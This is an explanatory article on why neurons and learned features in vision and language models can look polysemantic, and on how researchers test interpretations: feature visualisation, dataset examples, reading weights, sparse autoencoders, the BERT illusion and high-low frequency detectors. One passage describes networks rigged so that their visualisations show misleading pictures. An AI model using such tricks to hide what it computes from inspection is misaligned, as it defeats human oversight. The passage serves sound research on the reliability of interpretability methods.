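# Interpreting neurons and features that look disordered in vision and language models

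## Why a neuron or feature can look disordered

Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Much of this work involves finding which inputs make one small part of the network respond. Many parts respond to something easy to name, such as a curve, a wheel or a dog's head. Others respond to inputs that seem unrelated. A much-cited example comes from InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier trained on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. Neuron 55 in its layer mixed4e, written 4e:55, responds strongly to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

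In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) published pictures of what drives neuron 4e:55. They made the pictures by optimisation, starting from random noise, computing how a change in each pixel would alter the neuron's response, nudging the pixels to raise that response, and repeating. One run usually gives one picture, which may show only one of several things the neuron responds to, so they optimised several pictures at once and added a term to the objective that rewards differences between them. The resulting pictures showed cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that proposed studying networks neuron by neuron and connection by connection, gives a slightly different description of 4e:55 that includes cat legs and omits foxes. A person still has to look at the pictures and name what they show.

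Olah and colleagues say the neuron is not responding to some subtle visual property that cats and cars share, such as a curve or sheen. The pictures optimised to make it fire contain recognisable cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. Everything in such a picture is there because it made the neuron fire more, so if a shared sheen were enough, one would expect the pictures to contain the sheen without the whiskers.

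Unit 143 of layer mixed4a, in the same network, responded to photographs of dogs and also to a spoon. The first optimised picture resembled the top of a dog's head, but the more varied set included pictures with no eyes, which showed mostly fur texture. The spoon was close to dog fur in colour and texture. Since the same method found a property common to the dogs and the spoon, its failure to find one for the cats and the cars is decent evidence that they share none. However, the pressure to make pictures differ can add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes, and the method could still miss a shared property that no viewer would recognise.

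Neurons with several meanings make it hard to trace a network's reasoning through its connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections, which nobody can consider individually.

### Neurons, directions and circuits

A neuron multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight set during training, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. In InceptionV1 that function is ReLU, which replaces any negative number with zero. The output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron "fires" when its activation is high. Neurons sit in layers, each computing from the output of earlier ones. Early layers of a vision model contain detectors for edges and curves, and later layers contain ones for things like floppy ears. Distill, the online journal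 that published both works above, counts around 10,000 neurons in InceptionV1, few enough for a group of people to go through.

A layer's activations form a vector in a space with one axis per neuron, and a *direction* in that space is a weighted combination of neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations on a photograph are 3 and 4. The direction (1, 0) is the first neuron alone, so the activation along it is 3. The direction (0.6, 0.8) combines both neurons, and the activation along it is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Training may encode a property such as "there is a wheel here" along this combined direction. Then no single neuron represents wheels, and someone who inspects the neurons one by one will find that each responds to wheels and to any other property whose direction includes that neuron.

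This is why Olah and colleagues define features as directions and treat single neurons as a convenient special case. They use *circuit* to mean a set of features and the weights that connect them, such as a car detector and the wheel and window detectors that feed it.

Early on, researchers disagreed about whether neurons deserve special attention. Szegedy and colleagues found random directions about as meaningful as single neurons, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found neurons interpretable more often. *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but at a lower rate than neurons, which fits with both findings. One theoretical reason to expect some advantage for neurons is that ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes different from all other directions in the layer. Researchers call such axes a *privileged basis*. Still, if a random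 mixture of neurons can look meaningful, looking meaningful is fairly weak evidence.

### From images to text

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neuron at every position in the image, and each copy responds to the patch around its position. Nearly all language models are transformers, which work on *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the transformer as a set of components that all read from and write to a shared vector, the *residual stream*, with one for each token. Attention layers carry information between positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the ordinary neurons, transform each position separately. Every component adds its result to what is already in the stream.

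Vision models can also be transformers, with pieces of an image as tokens. So *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of neurons in vision models, takes its measurements at a spatial location in a convolutional network and at a token in a vision transformer.

In a language model, the word on which a unit fires may have little to do with why it fires, because attention can bring in information from an earlier sentence. Methods that adjust pixels slightly also don't transfer directly to text, because one word can't be moved slightly towards another. And the residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to be meaningful.

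In a language model, the final layer turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Components add their outputs to the stream, so whatever a unit writes there also reaches the final layer directly. Researchers can pass the direction that the unit writes through the final layer by itself and list the tokens whose probability it raises most, called the unit's *top output tokens*. This list ignores what later layers do with the unit's output, so for a unit early in the model it can be as puzzling as the inputs that activate the unit.

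Researchers also found neurons with several meanings in language models. Geva and colleagues (2020, cited in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*) found that the neurons they examined in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. Anthropic (2023) took the cat-and-car neuron as the starting point for a study of a small language model and concluded that the individual neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding".

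The usual remedy is to look for better units by training a second, smaller network. A *sparse autoencoder* takes the activations at one place in the model and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which typically has several times more entries than the activations have dimensions. If h is the activation vector, ĥ its reconstruction and z the list of strengths with which the dictionary entries are active, the standard version minimises

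‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many entries at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Each dictionary entry is a *learned feature*, and researchers can measure its activation on any input as they would a neuron's.

A sparse autoencoder describes activations at one point but doesn't explain the computation that produced them. A *transcoder* partly explains that computation. It also has a sparse dictionary, but it is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from that layer's input, so its features stand in for the layer's computation. A *cross-layer transcoder* reads at one layer and writes to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

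Learned features depend on the researcher's choices, such as the size of the dictionary. A good reconstruction does not prove that the dictionary has recovered the network's own parts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the more general point that, without further constraints, an unsupervised method cannot determine a unique way of splitting up the activations.

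### Polysemantic, multifaceted, pure

The glossary of *Zoom In* defines terms for describing what a feature responds to. A *latent variable* is an underlying property that varies from one input to the next. A *pure* feature responds to only one latent variable. A *multifaceted* feature responds to multiple different cases. A *polysemantic* feature is a multifaceted feature that responds to multiple unrelated latent variables. Neuron 4e:55 is polysemantic, whereas a neuron that responds to both left-facing and right-facing dog heads is multifaceted but not polysemantic, because the two cases are related.

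The glossary's definition depends heavily on the word "unrelated" but gives no test for it. Barez and colleagues offer something closer to a procedure. They call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts both activate it strongly and if intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour in ways associated with both concepts. The causal requirement is an improvement, but "distinct" is weaker than "unrelated", so the definition, read literally, might well count the dog-head neuron as polysemantic.

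Definitions of "feature" vary even more. In the 2020 glossary, a feature is any scalar function of the input, so 4e:55 is an impure feature. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, exclude 4e:55 by limiting the term to units of representation that cannot be split into simpler independent factors. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. They use "structure" because some concepts seem to need more than one direction. Fel, Kowal and Byun, in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, report that most concepts in the vision models they studied are multidimensional.

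Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to two uses of the word "feature". It can mean a thing inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, or a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* of a representation and the second its *content*. Apparent disorder always concerns the fit between the two. *Unit* is a neutral word for the vehicle and covers both neurons and learned features. A unit is apparently disordered if the inputs that activate it seem, on first inspection, to have no property in common.

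### Mysterious at first

Olah and colleagues wrote that many neurons are "initially mysterious" but that, in their experience, there is usually a simple explanation and the neuron turns out to be doing something quite natural. They based this on thousands of hours of looking at individual neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, and presented their general theses as speculative. They acknowledged that some researchers are sceptical, thinking that networks rely largely on texture and local patterns, or that seemingly meaningful neurons may have fooled the people who studied them. They also said that some neurons don't yield a human-understandable concept even when investigated seriously, and gave 4e:55 as an example.

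It is unclear how far "usually" applies to language models. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examined learned features in a language model and found that some fit familiar concepts but many are hard to interpret. Its analysis suggests that the features in prominent demonstrations may not be typical.

A unit might also look disordered because the people studying it can't describe what it represents. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts that a network uses consistently but that have no natural human description. A unit that represents such a concept could be orderly and still look like noise to everyone who studies it. Elsewhere in the same survey, though, they tie the word "feature" to concepts that humans can interpret.

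So when a unit's activating inputs seem to have nothing in common, quite different things may be going on:

- The unit may respond to a single property that nobody thought of looking for, as happened with the high-low frequency detectors of InceptionV1, which respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other.
- It may join several related cases that look different but count as the same thing for later layers, like dog heads facing left and right.
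- Unrelated meanings may share one neuron, perhaps through superposition, the storage of more features than there are neurons by means of overlapping directions.
- The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder may have the wrong grain, so that a learned feature lumps several properties together or covers only a ragged piece of one.
- The researcher may have put the inputs in the wrong order, so that a response which would rise and fall smoothly along some other scale appears erratic.
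- The unit's role may be visible only in its effect on later computation, in which case a longer list of inputs won't help.
- There may be no structure at all, and any pattern in the inputs comes from the person looking at them.

Several of these explanations can apply to the same unit. Neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, cat legs and cars. The faces and legs could well belong together as parts of one animal, but the cars make the neuron polysemantic. Pictures of what excites the neuron can't show whether later layers treat the faces and legs as one thing, so answering that requires tracing the weights from the neuron into those layers.

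## How researchers work out what a unit responds to

Ten neurons in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, fire on curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each fires most for curves at one orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to need a week to understand these neurons but spent months on them (*Curve Detectors*, 2020). Curves are convenient to study because a short program can draw any number of them, and mixed3b is close enough to the pixels that a person can follow every connection back to the input. Curve detectors are also useful for persuading sceptics, because they fall somewhere between edge detectors, which researchers broadly accept that vision networks contain, and ear or face detectors, which many doubt.

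Anyone who calls a neuron a curve detector makes several claims, and Cammarata and colleagues distinguish four. *Causality* means that curves themselves make the neuron fire, rather than something that tends to accompany them. *Generality* means that it fires on many sorts of curve, whatever their colour, brightness or texture. *Purity* means that it has no meaningful second function. *Family* means that the ten neurons detect the same shape at different orientations. Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that the neurons detect curves, and each can help researchers find a different kind of mistake.

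### Pictures made by optimisation

One argument is feature visualisation, the method that produced the pictures of cats and cars for neuron 4e:55. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, write the underlying problem as

x* = arg maxₓ [ a(x) − R(x) ]

Here x is an image, a(x) is the unit's activation on that image, and R(x) is a regulariser that penalises images that look unnatural.

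Without R, the method mostly produces noisy, finely repetitive patterns that excite the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* sorts the remedies into three families. In the first, researchers penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at every step, which also suppresses real edges. In the second, they shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive small changes can build up. In the third, they train a second model on real photographs and confine the search to images that are likely under that model. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell whether a detail came from the unit or from the second model.

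Feature visualisation can catch the mistake of confusing what makes a neuron fire with something that merely accompanies it. Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* gives the example of neuron 4b:409, which fires on photographs of dog heads. The photographs can't rule out that it detects only snouts, or a fur texture found only on heads. The optimised picture contains a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which favours the dog-head reading. The optimised pictures for the curve detectors always show curves.

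They show curves even when the researchers reward variety. The diversity term mentioned earlier works by comparing textures. For each picture in a batch, take the activations of one layer and compute a table G, called a Gram matrix, whose entry for neurons i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σ over positions (x, y) of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

The entry is large when the two neurons fire strongly at the same places in the picture, wherever those places are. The diversity term then compares the tables of every pair of pictures a and b:

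C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (vec Gₐ · vec G_b) / (‖vec Gₐ‖ ‖vec G_b‖)

where "vec" writes a table out as one long list. Each fraction is a cosine similarity. In a batch of two pictures, C is −2 if their tables are identical and 0 if the tables have nothing in common, so maximising C along with the activations pushes the pictures apart. For unit 9 of layer mixed5a, this produced several different kinds of ball. That the curve detectors still yielded only curves is good evidence that they don't respond about equally to two different things, as neuron 4e:55 does. It says less about a weak second response.

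Nguyen and colleagues got variety in a different way, by starting the optimisation from different images. Their network was a close variant of AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier. For an output neuron, which stands for one ImageNet class, the steps are:

1. Take the roughly 1,300 training images of the class and record each image's activations in the last layer before the output, a list of 4,096 numbers.
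2. Compress each list to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, then to two with t-SNE, a method that places similar items near each other on a map.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 images nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run the optimisation once per cluster, starting from the average image instead of from noise.

For the "grocery store" neuron, the resulting pictures include rows of produce in various colours, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front viewed from the car park. For two of the pictures, the network's top labels were "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. Ordinary optimisation tends to mix such scenes in one image.

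For a class neuron, the ImageNet labels show which images belong together. Hidden neurons have no labels, so Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 validation images that activated each one most. One hidden neuron produced a picture that seemed to blend a turtle with a scuba diver, and its top images also included whales and sharks. They suggested that it might detect "something underwater", but couldn't tell whether the neuron combined these things or their clusters were too coarse. The starting image doesn't always determine the result. For one neuron, runs that began from a photocopier and from a truck both ended in a yellow dog. The researcher also chooses the number of clusters, so the number of pictures doesn't show how many things a neuron responds to. Nguyen and colleagues say that how to find the true number is an open question.

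### Photographs from the whole range of activations

An optimised picture shows only what makes a neuron fire hardest, and so do the top dataset examples. A neuron could fire hardest on curves and also fire weakly, but far more often, on something unrelated. So for their argument from dataset examples, Cammarata and colleagues sampled ImageNet images at every activation level of one neuron, 3b:379, including negative ones, which they measured before ReLU set them to zero.

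The neuron fires in about 11% of cases. The images that activate it most strongly contain curves like the one in its optimised picture. Images with weaker activations contain curves that are too flat or slightly off-orientation. Those with activations around zero mostly contain straight lines or no arcs, and the most negative values come from curves turned more than 45 degrees away. One would expect this gradual decline from a curve detector, and it would not be visible in a list of top examples.

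Many of the images that activated the neuron most strongly were of clocks. To check whether the neuron detected clocks, the researchers used *attribution*, which measures how much each part of the input contributed to an activation. Before ReLU, the neuron's value is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives its exact contribution. Pictures made from these contributions showed curves.

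Nick Cammarata then took a fixed number of images from each band of the neuron's activation, over 800 in total. Without seeing the activations, he sorted them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The categories separated cleanly by activation level, although the neuron also fired on many images he had labelled as unrelated. Attribution revealed subtle curves in many of those. Labelling hundreds of curves had given him afterimages, and he could no longer tell faint curves from illusions.

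Weak activations are far more common than strong ones, but each contributes less to later layers, so their importance depends on how one counts them. Cammarata and colleagues therefore weighted each activation by its probability, so that an activation of 500 that occurs once in a thousand cases counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. The subtle curves they found make this plausible, but 45% is a large share to attribute to error.

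### Drawn and rotated images

Clear curves are rare in photographs and come with uncontrolled backgrounds, so Cammarata and colleagues drew curves by program, varied their orientation and curvature, and measured how neurons responded to each. Some simple drawings drove neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average activation on the dataset. Colour and filling made little difference, and photographs could not have provided this evidence that the neurons respond to curves in general.

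Drawings can also test whether the neuron fires on any shape with the right orientation. When the researchers drew angles, the neuron responded if one arm lined up with part of its preferred curve, and responded most when both did. The strongest response rose as they gradually rounded the corner, so an angle seems to excite the neuron to the extent that it resembles a curve. Straight edges at the right orientation also excite it somewhat, and a straight edge can be seen as a curve of infinite radius.

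The drawings also exposed a defect in the curve detectors. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes changed their activation by several standard deviations. The researchers could not explain why the detectors respond slightly more when short perpendicular lines stick out of the curve, like the markings on the rim of a clock. This may be an adaptation to objects such as clocks and wheels, or a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors.

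Researchers used joint tuning to test whether ten curve detectors form a family. They took photographs that excite one of the detectors, rotated them in small steps, and recorded all ten neurons. The resulting *tuning curves* plot each neuron's response against the angle of rotation. Each neuron has a single bump around its preferred angle, and as one stops firing the next one starts. If the neurons detected different things and only their optimised pictures looked alike, there would be no reason for rotation to shift the response from one to the next. There are some large gaps in the range of orientations they cover. Neurons that respond to curves at two orientations help to fill these gaps, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) recovered further curve detectors with a sparse autoencoder.

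### Reading the weights, and rewriting them

All the evidence so far comes from showing the network images and depends on someone thinking of, finding or generating the right ones. The remaining three arguments use the connections between units.

One way to work out what a unit responds to is to examine the weights that connect it to earlier units. A curve detector in mixed3b receives input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the layer before. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each simpler curve detector to the full one, with one weight for each relative position. Olah and colleagues found that when the two neurons have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve. The full detector therefore fires when the earlier layer has detected short pieces of curve at each point along an arc. Earlier detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights,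 so they suppress it. Reading weights this way can reveal a second cause of firing even if no dataset contains an example of it. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause in the curve detectors, though they add that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights.

Researchers also look at how later layers use the unit. Curve detectors, for example, feed neurons that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, with the weights one would expect. This check can expose a label that describes the unit's inputs well but misses its role. Even an apparent curve detector can be mislabelled in this way. In the layer after the curve detectors, neuron 4a:406 looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with puzzling responses at two other angles. It fires on photographs of the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so Cammarata and colleagues prefer to call it a tilted-circle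 detector. However, this argument depends on correct labels for the later neurons, which researchers had to establish by the same methods.

The last argument comes from building a replacement by hand. A person who claims to know how the network detects curves should be able to build a curve detector without copying its weights. According to Olah's slides, the team wrote a small Python program that fills in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these artificial neurons with the real ones on synthetic curves, and the responses roughly matched over a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons did not handle colours and textures as the originals do. This test exposes convincing explanations that leave out a necessary step, because a network built from one would fail. It would miss any other functions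 of the original neurons that the comparison didn't cover.

Together, the seven arguments make a strong case that these neurons detect curves. Olah and colleagues claim to have shown that any other stimuli that activate the neurons must be rare or cause weaker activations, but not that they have excluded all of them. None of the seven arguments compares the trained network with one that has random weights, which is a separate control.

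### Top examples that change with the dataset

Few units are studied for months. A researcher with thousands of units to label usually looks only at the examples that activate each one most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this can be badly misleading in BERT, an early transformer language model from Google.

The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through the model and recorded the final layer's vector for a special token at the start of each sentence. People commonly use this vector as a summary of the whole sentence. It has 768 coordinates, and the researchers treated each one as a neuron. The sentences came from four datasets: questions from the website Quora, two collections of text from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. In the Quora dataset, neuron 221 responded most to questions about what a particular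 song means. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the sentences it responded to most described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking out or handing over objects. A researcher who used only one of these datasets could have confidently drawn the wrong conclusion about what the neuron responds to.

To see how general the effect was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences and asked whether each set contained a pattern. Each set held either the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction, or ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from but not whether its sentences were random.

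| Source of the ten sentences | Sets annotated | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to several sources. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space of sentence vectors, distinct enough for a linear classifier to tell the datasets apart. Within a region, sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along *any* direction are likely to be neighbours and resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. Annotators also contributed. One found 40 patterns in 25 directions and another found 23 in 40, which suggests that some of the patterns depended on the annotator.

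Researchers studying BERT divided each of four datasets into five bands by activation and counted how often particular words appeared in each. About 1.9% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in all four datasets, far more than chance would produce, which suggests that BERT may have meaningful directions. This is another reason to look beyond the top examples, since a trend across the whole range can be real even when the top ten sentences suggest something else.

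The experiment is very strong evidence against trusting top examples. Its finding that neurons do no better than random directions is weaker evidence about the neurons inside MLP layers, because the "neurons" it tested are coordinates of the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

### Pictures that mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, did for optimised pictures what the BERT study did for top examples. They began by sabotaging a network. Suppose unit F in the last layer of InceptionV1 responds to feathers and unit D responds to donuts. They built a new unit A that responds to feathers in photographs but whose optimised picture shows a donut. The trick requires a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic pictures, including the noise from which optimisation starts. With k a very large number, the wiring amounts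 to

B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = ReLU(B + C)

On a photograph, E is 1, so the large negative term forces B to zero and A equals F. During optimisation, E is 0, so C is zero, A equals D, and every step improves the donut. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet dropped only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the pictures show the Mona Lisa by replacing D with a fixed pattern.

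A second attack, which needs no classifier, relies on the fact that optimised pictures usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does. The researchers added units that stay inactive until the activation passes the highest level seen on natural images. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, they made optimisation produce nearly the same picture for all 512 units of one layer, with no change in accuracy.

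Few people have a motive to sabotage a network in this way, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. If the optimised picture for a class explains how the network processes photographs of that class, the picture and the photographs should activate similar units. The researchers scored this similarity at each layer, with 1 meaning as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meaning as similar as two photographs of different classes. The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. They concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

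That conclusion seems too broad for curve detectors. The check used only units in the last layer, because their correct labels are known. The optimiser has many unnatural ways to excite a "cat" unit, because the picture passes through many layers before reaching it. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, and its optimised picture matches the photographs that excite it.

The paper also proves that knowing exactly where a function reaches its maximum and minimum isn't enough, in general, to predict whether its value at some other point is nearer the top or the bottom. This holds for neural networks as a class, and even for much simpler classes such as convex functions, because for every function there is another with the same extremes that behaves quite differently in between. The proof concerns what can be guaranteed and doesn't establish how often trained networks behave this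 way, but it does mean that evidence about what happens between the extremes has to come from somewhere else.

Much of the evidence about the curve detectors avoids these problems. Synthetic curves don't come from a dataset, so they avoid the problem with BERT's top examples, and reading the weights doesn't require one either. Sabotage like that of Geirhos and colleagues would also have been hard to hide from anyone who used all these methods. Photographs of feathers would contradict the picture of a donut, and anyone who read the weights into unit A would find the donut unit and the classifier. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised pictures to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always alongside other methods. They also warn that other researchers have shown how to manipulate natural examples.

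The seven arguments are less independent than they look, because some of them rely on optimised pictures. Olah describes using these pictures as "variable names" for neurons when reading weights, so a misleading picture of an early neuron would distort the interpretation of everything built from it. The attribution pictures that cleared up the confusion about the clocks also came from optimisation. The measured responses to drawn and rotated curves and the final comparison with the hand-written network don't depend on optimised pictures, so a reader who distrusts feature visualisation can still rely on those results.

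### What carries over to text

Dataset examples are the easiest method to apply to language models, since a researcher can run any text through a model and record where a unit fires, but it is hard to read enough of them. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, sorted the examples automatically for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. For each example, Foote multiplied the vector entering the MLP layer, entry by entry, by the neuron's input weights, then grouped examples whose products were similar. This is similar to the attribution step for the curve detectors, since the products show what made the neuron fire.

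One neuron's examples fell into six groups. Another neuron had a common behaviour and a rare one, and examples of the common one outnumbered the rest by almost 50 to 1. Someone who read twenty examples would probably miss the rare behaviour. Foote suggests that the method could help against the BERT illusion. However, the study used text from a single corpus and only examples that reached at least 75% of the neuron's maximum activation, so the method remains untested on other datasets and on weaker activations.

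Optimised inputs are harder to produce for text, but *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) develops a method for producing them for BERT. It also cites work from 2018 that synthesised inputs for single neurons in a small model of images and language.

Synthetic examples don't have this problem. To test whether neuron 221 responds to questions about songs, researchers could write such questions, replace each song with a recipe, and see whether the activation falls. Joint tuning requires a property that varies gradually. In text, the size of a number or the length of a line can take the place of an image's angle of rotation.

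Weights are harder to interpret in a language model because an MLP neuron takes its input from the residual stream, which mixes the outputs of many components. Transcoders make this easier by letting researchers trace connections between learned features instead of neurons. To study how the model uses a unit, researchers can list the output tokens it promotes most. They can also raise or lower the unit's activation and observe how the model's output changes, which is called *steering*.

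The hand-written replacement is probably the hardest method to carry over from vision models to language models. Researchers would have to supply all of the unit's inputs, including whatever attention brings in from earlier words. Even for the curve detectors, the hand-written version took hundreds of artificial neurons.

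## A strange visual feature explained by its weights

Curve detectors were easy to believe in because neuroscientists had already found them in the visual cortex of animals. In InceptionV1, the layer just before them, mixed3a, contains fifteen neurons that nobody had expected. The photographs that excite one of these neurons include a hummingbird's head, a microphone and the lettering of a watermark. Olah and colleagues say in *Zoom In* that the neurons confused them at first. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss and colleagues, 2021) explains what the neurons respond to and how the network computes it. The work was partly a response to the worry that this style of research might only succeed with features people already find intuitive.

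Each photograph contains a change in *spatial frequency*, which is how often a pattern repeats per unit of distance. It is high in feathers, fur and print, and low in an out-of-focus lawn. Each of the fifteen neurons fires when one side of its patch contains high-frequency detail and the other side contains low-frequency detail. The neurons differ in the angle of the boundary between the two sides.

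### What makes the neurons fire

The optimised pictures for these neurons all show dense texture on one side and something smoother on the other. Schubert and colleagues also made a varied set of pictures for neuron 3a:136, using the diversity term that separated the cats from the cars in neuron 4e:55. The details changed from picture to picture but the contrast in frequency stayed, so the researchers were "reasonably confident" that the neuron has no second meaning. Some other patterns appeared along the dividing line, but the researchers think these probably lie outside the part of the image that really affects the neuron.

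Schubert and colleagues then collected the ImageNet patches that excite 3a:136 most. Many show a sharp, textured object in front of a blurred background, such as the latticework of a microphone, the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head, or the rubber dots on the pointing stick of a ThinkPad laptop. The neuron also fires where the frequency changes but no object ends, such as where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, or on the text of a watermark. They therefore reject the label of object boundary detector, which the first group of patches alone might suggest.

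To measure the tuning curves, the researchers drew images with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other, and varied both the angle and the ratio between the two frequencies. They varied the ratio because they didn't know how large a difference the neurons need, and because a preference for one angle is more convincing if it holds at several ratios. Each neuron responded over a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered the full 360 degrees. Half a turn swaps the fine and coarse sides of a high-low pattern, whereas a line would look the same, so covering all the angles takes separate neurons for "fine on the left" and "fine on the right".

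There is less evidence here than for the curve detectors. The photographs include only images that activate the neuron strongly. Olah and colleagues say that all seven of their arguments for curve detectors can be adapted to these neurons, but Schubert and colleagues present no hand-written replacement and rely much more on the weights.

### Two ways to get an orientation

Schubert and colleagues considered two explanations of how a neuron in mixed3a comes to respond at one angle only.

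The previous layer, conv2d2, might already contain neurons that detect a change from fine to coarse at a particular angle. In the extreme case, a neuron in mixed3a would simply pass on the activation of one of these neurons. It might instead refine several of them, as the curve detectors do with the smaller curve detectors that feed them.

Alternatively, conv2d2 might contain only neurons that respond to fine texture or to coarse texture, whatever its angle. The angle would then come from how the weights are arranged, with fine texture exciting the neuron in one half of its patch and inhibiting it in the other.

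The researchers call the first the "equivariant→equivariant" hypothesis and the second "invariant→equivariant". A neuron is *invariant* to rotation if turning the image doesn't change its response. *Equivariance* is a property of a whole family of neurons, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, define with the standard formula

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

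Here x is an image patch, f(x) is the list of activations of all the neurons in the family, and g is a rotation. On the left, g rotates the patch, and on the right it reorders the list so that each activation moves to the neuron for the new angle. Rotating the patch therefore gives the same activations as reordering the list. In trained networks this holds only approximately, and some families are missing rotated copies.

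The two hypotheses predict different weights. If conv2d2 already contains oriented detectors, each neuron in mixed3a should take input from the earlier neurons that match its angle. If it doesn't, all fifteen neurons should take input from the same earlier neurons and differ only in where they apply positive and negative weights.

For neuron 3a:110, most of the earlier neurons fall into two groups. One group excites it on the left of its patch and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. The remaining high-low frequency detectors show the same split at different angles. The researchers were surprised to find that the two groups had the same members for every detector. One group responds to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones, as the invariant→equivariant hypothesis predicts.

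### Compressing the weights into two factors

People are good at seeing two groups in a page of small coloured grids, so Schubert and colleagues checked the grouping with *non-negative matrix factorisation*, a method that approximates a large table of numbers by combining a few simple patterns. With two patterns, it can be written as

W[d, p, c] ≈ S₁[d, p] · C₁[c] + S₂[d, p] · C₂[c]

W[d, p, c] is the weight from earlier neuron c, at position p in the patch, to detector d. The list C₁ gives the share of each earlier neuron in the first factor, and the grid S₁ gives the strength and sign with which detector d uses that factor at each position. C₂ and S₂ do the same for the second factor. The researchers required C₁ and C₂ to be non-negative but let S₁ and S₂ take either sign, which makes the factorisation "one-sided". Each factor is then a sum of neurons that act together, and it can excite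 the detector at one position and inhibit it at another.

The method has no information about spatial frequency, and it would return two factors for almost any table of weights. So the researchers had to find out what these two respond to. They optimised a picture for each factor, as one would for a single neuron, and got a generic fine texture for one and a generic coarse texture for the other. They also drew images with a single frequency each and rotated them. The factors responded according to the frequency and mostly ignored the angle. (The test patterns themselves change slightly when rotated, because the researchers built them from cosine waves at right angles.)

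Each factor combines several neurons. The five largest entries in the high-frequency list run from 0.93 to 0.55, and those in the low-frequency list from 0.44 to 0.34. The researchers repeated the analysis one layer further back, in conv2d1, and found a similar pair of factors. To do this, they had to ignore the nonlinear functions between the layers, which they concede is not a great approximation.

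In the spatial grids, fine and coarse texture have nearly opposite weights, so where one excites a detector, the other inhibits it about equally. The effect is easier to see in a simplified detector with two positions, where fine texture has a weight of +1 on the left and −1 on the right, and coarse texture has the opposite weights. The activation is the weighted sum after ReLU.

| Left side | Right side | Weighted sum | Activation | Activation of a detector with all signs reversed |
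|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Coarse | 2 | 2 | 0 |
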